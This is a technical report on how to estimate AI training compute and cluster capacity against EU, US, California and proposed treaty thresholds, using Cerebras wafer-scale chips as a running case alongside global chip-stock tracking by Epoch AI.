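A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 3 × 10²⁴ generating private data for it crosses the EU threshold, even if it threw away nine-tenths of that data.

### The Commission's two methods

The first method starts from the hardware:

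C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of hardware units, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one unit and U its average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second method starts from the model. For large language models that use every parameter for every token, the Commission gives the approximation

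C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and must document their assumptions. A report of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would meet this standard even if the true total were 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

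The guidelines define H as "peak theoretical performance" without specifying dense or sparse. Their example suggests dense, since it uses 989 teraFLOP/s, the H100's dense 16-bit speed. But the definition would not help a developer whose chip has no published dense figure.

The word "utilisation" can also mislead. In the formula, it means the arithmetic a chip does as a share of the most it could do. Nvidia's standard monitoring software reports the share of time in which a GPU was running anything at all, which can be above 90% while the chip does 40% of the arithmetic it could.

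### A run on 1,000 wafers

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 WSE-3s for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. At the estimated dense peak of 15.6 petaFLOP/s, each wafer averages 6.25 petaFLOP/s and the run uses 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold and about half the American one.

| Speed assumed for each unit | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | Estimated total (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ |
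|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, dense | 0.99 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| WSE-3, dense | 15.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| WSE-3, dense, if its clock is 1.4 GHz | 20.2 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| WSE-3, advertised sparse speed | 125 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

An analyst who heard only "1,000 chips" and assumed they were H100s would conclude that none of the three laws' thresholds applied, while one who used the speed in Cerebras's announcement would conclude that they all did. The uncertainty about the wafer's clock speed does not matter here. At 29%, it is also within the Commission's margin, though it leaves almost no room for any other error.

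The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its 19th day, so the developer has to notify the AI Office by about day 33, with most of the training still to come. Calculating with the sparse speed would put the crossing on day 3. The developer could continue with reinforcement learning on the same wafers for another 95 days before the total reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer is unlikely to make the eightfold error, because it can measure training speed. If each wafer performs 6.25 petaFLOP/s, that is 40% of the dense peak or 5% of the advertised peak, and multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives the same answer. The error comes from combining a peak from one source with a utilisation from another, which outsiders nearly always have to do. They may take the 40% familiar from GPUs, which refers to the dense peak, and apply it to the advertised peak. On the WSE-2, the training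 measurements in an earlier section came to about 25%, which would reduce this run to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Checking the hardware against the model

Suppose the developer discloses that the model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The second method gives 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the dense estimate to within 2%. The sparse estimate would be right only if the developer had trained the model on 162 trillion tokens.

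The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two when the inputs are sound. A factor-of-eight gap is a strong sign that one input is wrong, and on Cerebras hardware a gap of exactly eight suggests that it is the peak speed. Dividing the model-based total by the number of wafers and the training time gives the achieved speed, 6.2 petaFLOP/s per wafer, without assuming a peak speed.

This check can fail if both estimates are wrong but happen to agree. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and P should include only the parameters in use. Suppose a model has 3.2 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion at a time. An analyst who put the total into the formula would get 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same as the sparse hardware estimate. Both estimates would be over California's threshold, and their agreement would hide the errors.

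The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission says this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. That can't be the right test, because a model with a billion parameters would pass it with a text of several billion tokens. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the context with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters. For a model 16,384 numbers wide, the omitted work is about 10% of the total at 20,000 tokens and could approach half at 100,000. Training on long documents could therefore use up the 30% margin by itself.

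Recomputation causes a smaller discrepancy in the other direction. To save memory, a chip may discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. This can add two operations per parameter and token to the usual six. A count taken from the hardware will include them although the Commission says they need not count, so it could be a third too high. (A third of the true figure is a quarter of the reported one, so the developer would still be within the margin.)

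Outsiders often can't do this check, because developers tend to keep the number of parameters (P) and tokens (D) secret. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. Requiring developers to disclose P and D, or the achieved speed, would help outsiders verify this more than a count of chips would.

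### Zeros that the chip skips

The sparse estimate of 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is wrong for an ordinary model, but it is meaningful for one in which seven-eighths of the weights are zero throughout training. If the wafers skip every multiplication by zero and still perform 6.25 petaFLOP/s of actual computation, they do the equivalent of 50 petaFLOP/s. The sparse estimate is then the number of operations that a chip unable to skip zeros would have to perform.

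The model-based method gives the same two totals, the larger from counting all the parameters and the smaller from counting only the nonzero ones. The Commission describes its method as estimating "the number of operations performed", which favours the smaller total because a chip doesn't perform the operations it skips.

Under this reading, a developer could train a model on WSE-3s with 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations and stay below California's threshold. Another developer could train an identical model on hardware that multiplies by all the zeros, use 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations and cross it. The law is meant to identify frontier models, yet it would treat these two equally capable models differently. Counting the skipped operations would fix this, but it would also include arithmetic that had no effect on the model. The smaller count is easier to defend from the law's wording, at least until developers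 train leading models on hardware that skips the zeros.

The same question applies to Nvidia's pattern of two zeros in every four weights, where the sparse peak is twice the dense peak. In both cases, the analyst should use the dense peak with a count of operations actually performed, even if the model contains zeros.

### Short numbers

The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. TPP, the score used for export controls, multiplies speed by bit length, so anyone converting TPP scores to training totals has to remove that weighting.

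Precision does not affect the model-based method, because a multiplication counts as one multiplication at any bit length. The hardware method requires the chip's peak for the number format used in training. An H100 that trains at 40% of its dense 8-bit peak performs 792 teraFLOP/s. An analyst who assumed 16-bit numbers and the same 40% would get 396 teraFLOP/s, half the true figure. If a run uses several formats, the developer has to calculate each part separately.

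The WSE-3's 8-bit arithmetic appears to be limited to integers. California's threshold explicitly includes integer operations, but the EU's is stated in floating-point operations, so it might be unclear whether the EU threshold covers a model trained mostly in integer arithmetic.

### Mixed fleets and generated text

When a developer uses several types of hardware, the Commission tells it to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of units of each type. This works for the peak, but if the developer averages utilisation in the same way, the result is wrong because one wafer has the same weight as one GPU.

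If 1,000 WSE-3s run at 25% utilisation and 10,000 H100s at 40%, the wafers perform 3,900 petaFLOP/s and the GPUs 3,960, for a total of about 7,860. The combined formula uses the average utilisation per unit, which is 38.6% because there are ten times as many GPUs. It gives 9,860 petaFLOP/s, which is 25% too high. Calculating each type separately avoids this error and takes one extra line.

Different kinds of work also need separate utilisation figures. Wafers are good at generating text, so a developer may use them to produce private training data, and the compute used for this counts towards the EU total. When He and colleagues generated text for a single user on a WSE-2, they used only about 0.5% of its peak arithmetic speed. At that rate, 1,000 WSE-3s would perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. An analyst who assumed the 40% typical of training would get 1.6 × 10²⁵, enough to cross the EU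 threshold without any training. Serving many requests at once raises utilisation, so the true total could lie anywhere between these figures. The number of tokens is a better starting point, because generating each one takes about two operations per parameter.

### Thresholds on clusters

A government can also set a threshold on installed capacity, which it can check before anyone trains a model. The US did this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023). The order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, any computing cluster that met these conditions:

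1. Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. Networking of over 100 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through one another.
3. It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI.

A cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

The order did not mention sparsity. Reaching its threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second takes 6,400 WSE-3s at their dense speed but 800 at their advertised sparse speed. The 1,000 wafers in the example would have reached about a sixth of the threshold at the dense speed but exceeded it by 25% at the sparse speed.

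In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed rule closed this gap by applying the limit of 10²⁰ "without sparsity" and counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. It also raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits a second and left out the requirement for a single data centre. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

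The proposal still did not specify a precision. In dense arithmetic, a B300 performs 2.25 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 13.5 at 4-bit. Reaching the limit therefore takes 44,400 B300s if it is measured at 16-bit, or 7,400 if 4-bit formats count as suitable for training.

Neither text explained where to measure network speed. The twelve links of a Cerebras CS-3 together carry 1,200 gigabits a second, well over both limits, but no single link carries more than 100. An operator could therefore have argued that a CS-3 cluster of any size fell outside the order. That argument is weak, because a machine's connection to the network is naturally the sum of its links, but a short definition could settle the question.

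President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its rule. AGORA's entry for the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as defunct.

### One wafer at the limit of a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances and leave current applications available. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives three thresholds for training: monitoring above 10²² FLOP, a ban on further training of existing models above 10²³, and a ban on all training above 10²⁴. The 1,000 wafers in the example would reach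 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

The treaty would also cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI chose these limits to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP, half a year for 10²³ and five years for 10²⁴.

The definitions are in *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. They are unusually precise about hardware. One H100-equivalent is 990 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers or a TPP of 15,840, and the TPP must be "non-sparse". Sixteen come to 15,840 teraFLOP/s or a TPP of 253,440. (The number 15,840 appears twice because the bit length is also 16. A reader who confused the two would set the limit for a whole cluster at a single H100.)

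A WSE-3 has an estimated TPP of 250,000, or 15.8 H100-equivalents. This is 1.4% below the limit, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

| Chip and assumption | TPP | H100-equivalents | Over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3, one-eighth of the advertised speed | 250,000 | 15.8 | No |
| WSE-3, scaled up from the WSE-2's published speed | 254,100 | 16.04 | Yes |
| WSE-3, clock of 1.4 GHz | 323,000 | 20.4 | Yes |
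| WSE-3 Turbo | 500,000 | 31.6 | Yes |

The first two rows are reasonable estimates for the same chip, but they fall on opposite sides of the limit. If the first is right, Cerebras could push the wafer over the limit by enabling 12,400 of its 70,000 disabled cores. Published figures don't show which estimate is right, so an inspector would need a dense rating from Cerebras or a measurement of the clock speed.

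The two halves of the definition of an H100-equivalent can also give different results. Seven B300s are below the limit when measured by 16-bit speed, but five are above it when measured by TPP, where the B300 scores highest on 4-bit numbers. The draft bases a cluster's capacity on the sum of its chips' TPP, so a cluster can have at most four B300s and stay below the limit.

The draft counts training totals differently. It takes the actual number of FLOP in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If equivalence goes by bit length, a 32-bit operation counts twice and an 8-bit operation still counts once, so a developer can't lower its total by using numbers shorter than 16 bits.

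### When the network is inside the chip

Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate hosts or chassis is over 25 gigabits a second, or if someone has networked them to work together. One of the draft's examples is three servers of eight H100s in the same building, which count even if no cable connects them.

A single WSE-3 has no traffic between hosts, because its network runs across the silicon. The draft still counts the whole wafer, because it adds up the TPP of each chip and the wafer's TPP includes all 900,000 cores. The executive order also counted a machine's full capacity, even though the machine's internal connections were not data-centre networking.

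The networking test starts to matter with the second wafer. Two WSE-3s in one building have 31.6 H100-equivalents and are clearly covered. If they are in different cities, have little bandwidth between them and do separate work, each is counted on its own, and whether the treaty applies depends on the 1.4% margin. The draft's phrase "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" is ambiguous, because seventeen unconnected H100s in seventeen countries are literally a set. But that reading would leave the careful definition of a networked cluster without a purpose.

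The bandwidth tests would give meaningless results if applied inside the chip. Going by the WSE-2's figures, the link between two neighbouring cores carries about 35 gigabits a second in each direction. If each core counted as a machine, its links would pass the treaty's 25-gigabit test but fail the executive order's 100-gigabit test, even though the cores are far more tightly connected than the servers in any data centre. The tests suit machines with a few fast links, but a wafer has over a million slower ones. A definition that covers both kinds of hardware should count each processor at its full dense peak performance and apply the networking test only to connections between processors.

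## Counting the world's stock of compute and its growth

No public register records how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made one of the most detailed estimates, which it describes in its *Methodology*. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

The method for estimating chip sales depends on what each company discloses. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI processors every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among products using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each product's share by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025. At about $11,400 each, that is roughly 400,000 chips.

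Google buys its own AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue. The price of a TPU is estimated by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the chip's estimated production cost, which takes die size and yield into account. For Huawei, the group combines estimates by outside analysts.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts the unit counts to H100-equivalents using the ratio of each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed to the H100's, so sparse ratings don't affect the totals. It counts a package as one chip however many dies it has, so Nvidia's claim of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which counted dies, becomes 3 million packages. At about 2.5 H100s per package, the figure for a GB200 rack, these equal 7.5 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying the 6 million dies by 2.5 would add 7.5 million more, which is over a third of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents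 that Epoch AI estimates for all the chips it had tracked by the end of 2025.

Cerebras is missing from the series because there is little public information on its shipments. Epoch AI believes all the designers it leaves out have less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this partly on supplies of high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but the WSE-3 uses neither, so those supplies can't be used to cap Cerebras's share. Revenue is a better guide. At $1 million a system, the company's $110.6 million of hardware revenue in the first quarter of 2026 would represent about 110 wafers, equivalent to 1,700 H100s in 16-bit computing performance. This excludes the wafers that Cerebras keeps and rents out.

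Other series start from buildings or whole clusters. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits, which show their power capacity. It puts Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1.1 gigawatts and about 700,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are plausible for Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which is rated at 500 watts and two-thirds of an H100's performance. The roughly one million chips needed to match that compute would draw half a gigawatt, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre typically needs twice the rated power of its chips.

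The main study of clusters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Pilz and colleagues compiled data on more than 500 systems. Their dataset has since become Epoch AI's GPU Clusters explorer, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the total stock of AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months.

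| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock | Since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Total stock | 2025 | 3 times |
| Compute added each quarter | 2023 | 6 times |
| Compute added each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | To 2025 | 2.5 times |

The figure for 2025 is from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the last row is from Pilz and colleagues.

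The stock and the additions to it can grow at different rates for a while, but if additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The 3.3 figure includes the surge of 2023, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the stock by 36, while 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 16. Bogaart and colleagues also mention evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

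The choice of measure matters even more. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduces an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the same hardware grew 2.6 times.

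### Converting one WSE-3 into H100s

Anyone adding Cerebras to a tracker would have to decide how many H100s to count each wafer as, and the answer depends on what the series is for.

| Measure | WSE-3 | H100 | H100-equivalents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 15.6 petaFLOP/s | 0.99 petaFLOP/s | 16 | How much 16-bit arithmetic could it do at most? |
| Dense 8-bit speed | 15.6 or 31.3 petaFLOP/s | 1.98 petaFLOP/s | 8 or 16 | How much would it add to Epoch AI's total? |
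| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | 814 mm² | 57 | How much advanced silicon does it contain? |
| Power | 25 kW | 0.7 kW | 36 | How much electricity does it need? |
| Memory capacity | 44 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 0.55 | How large a model can it hold? |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 terabytes/s | 3.35 terabytes/s | 6,300 | How fast can it read a model that fits? |

The bandwidth ratio is 7,000 if the H100's figure is rounded to 3 terabytes a second, as in earlier calculations.

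The 8-bit row has two values because sources differ on the wafer's 8-bit speed. Xie and colleagues give the same dense speed for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which would make the wafer equivalent to eight H100s in Epoch AI's series. Lockwood's notes list twice as many operations per core at 8 bits, which would make it equivalent to sixteen. Epoch AI notes that the choice of bit length rarely matters, but the WSE-3 may be an exception.

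A newer reference chip would change the result again. Xie and colleagues compare each chip in the number format that customers are likely to use, which is 4-bit for Nvidia's B300. The B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOP/s in that format, so one wafer is equivalent to only 1.2 B300s, compared with seven at 16 bits.

### Breaks in the series

Counting chips as units understates growth in the number of dies when newer packages contain more of them, as with Huawei's recent chips. The Ascend 910B has one die, and the newer 910C has two. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, then 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025.

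| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.8 times |
| Dies | 500,000 | 1.4 million | 2.8 times |
| H100-equivalents | 180,000 | 530,000 | 2.9 times |

Counting packages would have missed much of the growth. Counting dies tracks compute closely here because the two products use similar dies, but it would not work across companies or over several generations.

Better chips can also make compute grow faster than chip counts within a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to 800,000 chips, while their total compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% faster than in the previous quarter.

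Wafer-scale chips can lower the unit count without reducing compute. If a company replaced 16,000 H100s with 1,000 WSE-3s, its chip count would fall by 94% and its average speed per chip would rise sixteenfold, but its total dense 16-bit speed would barely change.

A third kind of break comes from mixing sparse and dense ratings. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* uses dense speeds for individual chips, but people who compile data on clusters often have only the owner's announcement. For example, Condor Galaxy 3, one of the clusters Cerebras builds with G42, has 64 WSE-3s and an advertised speed of 8 exaFLOP/s. That is 125 petaFLOP/s per wafer, which is the sparse rating. The cluster's dense speed is 1 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 1,000 H100s, instead of the 8,000 calculated from the advertised speed.

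Condor Galaxy 1 has 64 WSE-2 chips and is advertised at 4 exaFLOP/s, but the chips' dense ratings add up to 0.48 exaFLOP/s. Before using any database of clusters, an analyst should divide the listed performance of each Cerebras system by its number of chips and compare the result with the chip's dense rating. An uncorrected entry distorts a series of leading systems the most, because such a series keeps only the largest values.

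### Speed per chip, per square millimetre, per watt and per dollar

Dividing speed by area, power or price removes the effect of chip size. The next table gives these ratios for dense 16-bit speed, with the H100 set to 1.

| Chip | Speed per chip | Per mm² | Per watt | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blackwell in a GB200 rack | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
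| WSE-3 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 32 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Unknown |

The power figures are 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100, 1,200 for the Blackwell package and 25,000 for the WSE-3. The Turbo draws about twice as much as the WSE-3.

The prices are for complete systems, divided by the number of processors. Based on figures from Epoch AI, they are about $25,000 for an A100 in 2020, $35,000 for an H100 and $46,500 for a Blackwell package. Cerebras's price is less certain. Xie and colleagues compare a wafer with about $1 million of GPU hardware and estimate that the parts for one system cost $450,000. At $1 million, the wafer provides about half as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. It would match the H100 at about $550,000, which is only about $100,000 more than the estimated cost of the parts.

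From the A100 to the H100, speed per chip roughly tripled, and so did speed per mm², because the two dies are almost the same size. From the H100 to Blackwell, speed per chip rose by a factor of 2.5 but speed per mm² by only 1.3, because most of the per-chip gain came from doubling the silicon. The WSE-3 is far ahead per chip but behind the H100 on the other three measures, which is reasonable for a product that Cerebras sells mainly for its memory bandwidth.

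Improvements in performance per dollar and per watt also account for part of the growth in compute, and both can be calculated without defining a chip. Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their acquisition cost doubled every 13 months. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year and higher spending accounted for the rest. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold each year, which implies that performance per watt improved at about the same rate.

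### The 2022 forecast of GPU performance

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) forecast that GPU progress would stop between roughly 2027 and 2035. The forecast combined two models, both fitted to data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. One related a GPU's performance to its features, and the other projected how those features would change. Transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all past progress. The forecast assumed that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom.

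That assumption limits how many cores fit in a given area, but not the area itself. Progress stops when transistors stop shrinking only if the number of cores per GPU also stops growing. That would be expected if every GPU had one die, since the largest dies were already close to the reticle limit. But a package with several dies can have more cores without smaller transistors.

Blackwell is an early example. Its standard version, the B200, has 2.27 times the H100's dense 16-bit speed, but each of its two dies is only 1.14 times as fast as the H100's single die. The first model's finding about cores still fits, because the second die adds cores, but the projection of how many cores a GPU can have is weaker.

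Packaging could delay the predicted stop by about a decade. The Asterisk essay *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, which relies on the same two drivers, gives the doubling time of GPU speed as roughly two years. If dies stopped improving today, a manufacturer could maintain that pace by doubling the number of dies per package every two years. Starting from two dies, it would take about ten years to reach sixty, as many large dies as fit on a wafer. The wafer-scale chip shows that a single processor of that size is feasible, though it is harder to cool and supply with data.

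This would not sustain the trends that matter most for total compute, because sixty unimproved dies use thirty times as much silicon as two, and about thirty times as much power. The forecast may therefore be wrong about speed per GPU but roughly right about speed per mm². The period it covers has not started, so it is too early to judge either prediction.

### Estimating OpenAI's Cerebras order from its power

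OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras hardware, an order Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. The order is stated in power, so the number of chips has to be estimated. A WSE-3 uses 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could supply at most 30,000 of them. Each WSE-3 equals 15.8 H100s in dense 16-bit speed, so 30,000 would equal about 470,000 H100s.

This is an upper limit for the WSE-3 because it assumes the chips use all the power. Each system also has pumps and conventional processors, and Cerebras systems need unusually heavy cooling. Xie and colleagues report that the company's Oklahoma data centre chills water to 5°C, while Nvidia's GB200 racks can accept water at up to 45°C and often need no chillers. If the 750 megawatts covers the whole facility, and the facility needs twice the power of its chips, the order is for half as many chips.

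| Assumption | Power per wafer | Wafers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3, no overhead | 25 kW | 30,000 | 474,000 |
| WSE-3, 40% overhead | 35 kW | 21,400 | 338,000 |
| WSE-3, 100% overhead | 50 kW | 15,000 | 237,000 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, no overhead | 50 kW | 15,000 | 474,000 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, 100% overhead | 100 kW | 7,500 | 237,000 |

Switching to the Turbo halves the number of wafers but leaves the number of H100-equivalents unchanged, because the Turbo doubles both speed and power. It also halves the total memory, from 1,320 to 660 terabytes if there is no overhead. Deliveries run until 2028, so some could use a later design. A wafer with twice the speed per watt would double the H100-equivalents in every row.

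The value of the deal gives a rough check on the number of wafers. According to Xie and colleagues, OpenAI accounts for essentially all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion backlog of orders. That is $820,000 per wafer if the deal covers 30,000 wafers, and $1.64 million if it covers 15,000. Each wafer's share would have to cover $450,000 of parts as well as several years of electricity and data-centre space. Both prices are possible, but the higher one leaves a more normal profit margin, so the deal seems more likely to cover 15,000 to 20,000 WSE-3s, or their equivalent in Turbos, than 30,000.

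Cooling equipment can provide a similar check on a single site. The Oklahoma plant has 6,000 tons of cooling capacity. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so the plant can remove 21 megawatts, enough for at most about 840 WSE-3s. Pumps, other computers and any spare chillers would lower that number.

Analysts also need to know which company made the chips that the power will run. Epoch AI estimates developers' compute partly from the power capacity they disclose, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. With 100% overhead, 750 megawatts of Blackwells in GB200 racks would equal about 790,000 H100s in 16-bit speed, more than three times the figure for wafers using the same power. Converting OpenAI's Cerebras capacity at the rate for GPUs would therefore greatly overstate its compute.

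Leaving Cerebras out makes little difference to a total based on arithmetic performance. Even at its largest, the order is 474,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the order will be about 0.15% of it by the end of 2028.

Measuring memory gives very different results. If the 20 million H100-equivalents each have about as much memory bandwidth as an H100, 15,000 WSE-3s would have nearly five times their combined bandwidth but only 0.04% of their memory capacity. A series based on either measure would be misleading as a general index of compute.

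### Starting from foundry wafers

Estimates of the world's compute can also start from a foundry's output. At the yields of 44% to 67% calculated earlier, one wafer produces 26 to 40 H100s. It could instead produce 13 to 20 B200s, which match 30 to 46 H100s in dense 16-bit speed, or one WSE-3, which matches 16 H100s.

Which chip company receives the wafers matters as much as how many it receives. Ten thousand wafers could become 160,000 H100-equivalents at Cerebras or up to 460,000 at Nvidia. OpenAI's order, if it is for 15,000 to 30,000 WSE-3s over three years, would require only about 420 to 830 wafers a month.

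Amazon's Trainium2 provides a test of this approach. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million of the chips that year. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, called this an underestimate. They had estimated that two data-centre campuses would hold 1.3 million, assumed that these were about half of all Trainium2s, and calculated a total of 2.5 million by the end of 2025.

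In February 2026 Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million chips. Epoch AI now assigns about 1.1 million of those to 2025, in line with the packaging forecast. The count of 1.3 million at the two campuses was somewhat high, since a later estimate put it at about 1 million, but doubling it was the larger mistake. Satellite images can show how much one site holds, but they provide little information about chips elsewhere.

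| Method | What it estimated | Estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and price | Hopper packages | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Revenue and price | Blackwell packages | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Data centres, scaled up | All Trainium2s | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |
| Packaging capacity | Trainium2s made in 2025 | 1.1–1.4 million | About 1.1 million (partly estimated) | 0 to +27% |

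The Nvidia figures run to October 2025 and exclude China. The Hopper result is a weaker test than the Blackwell result because Epoch AI raised its price estimates partly to fit the sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. One success doesn't prove that the packaging method is generally better, and the method can't detect chips that don't use TSMC's packaging, such as those from Cerebras, which assembles its wafers itself.

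Cerebras's revenue is hard to convert to a number of chips because the company both sells systems and rents them out, and an estimate based on power is uncertain by a factor of two. Nearly every wafer becomes a product, so the company's orders at TSMC would probably give the number of chips to within a few per cent, apart from the delay between ordering a wafer and installing it. The compute would be less certain because the same wafer can become a WSE-3 or a Turbo, which is twice as fast, and the unresolved clock speed adds as much as 29% to the uncertainty.
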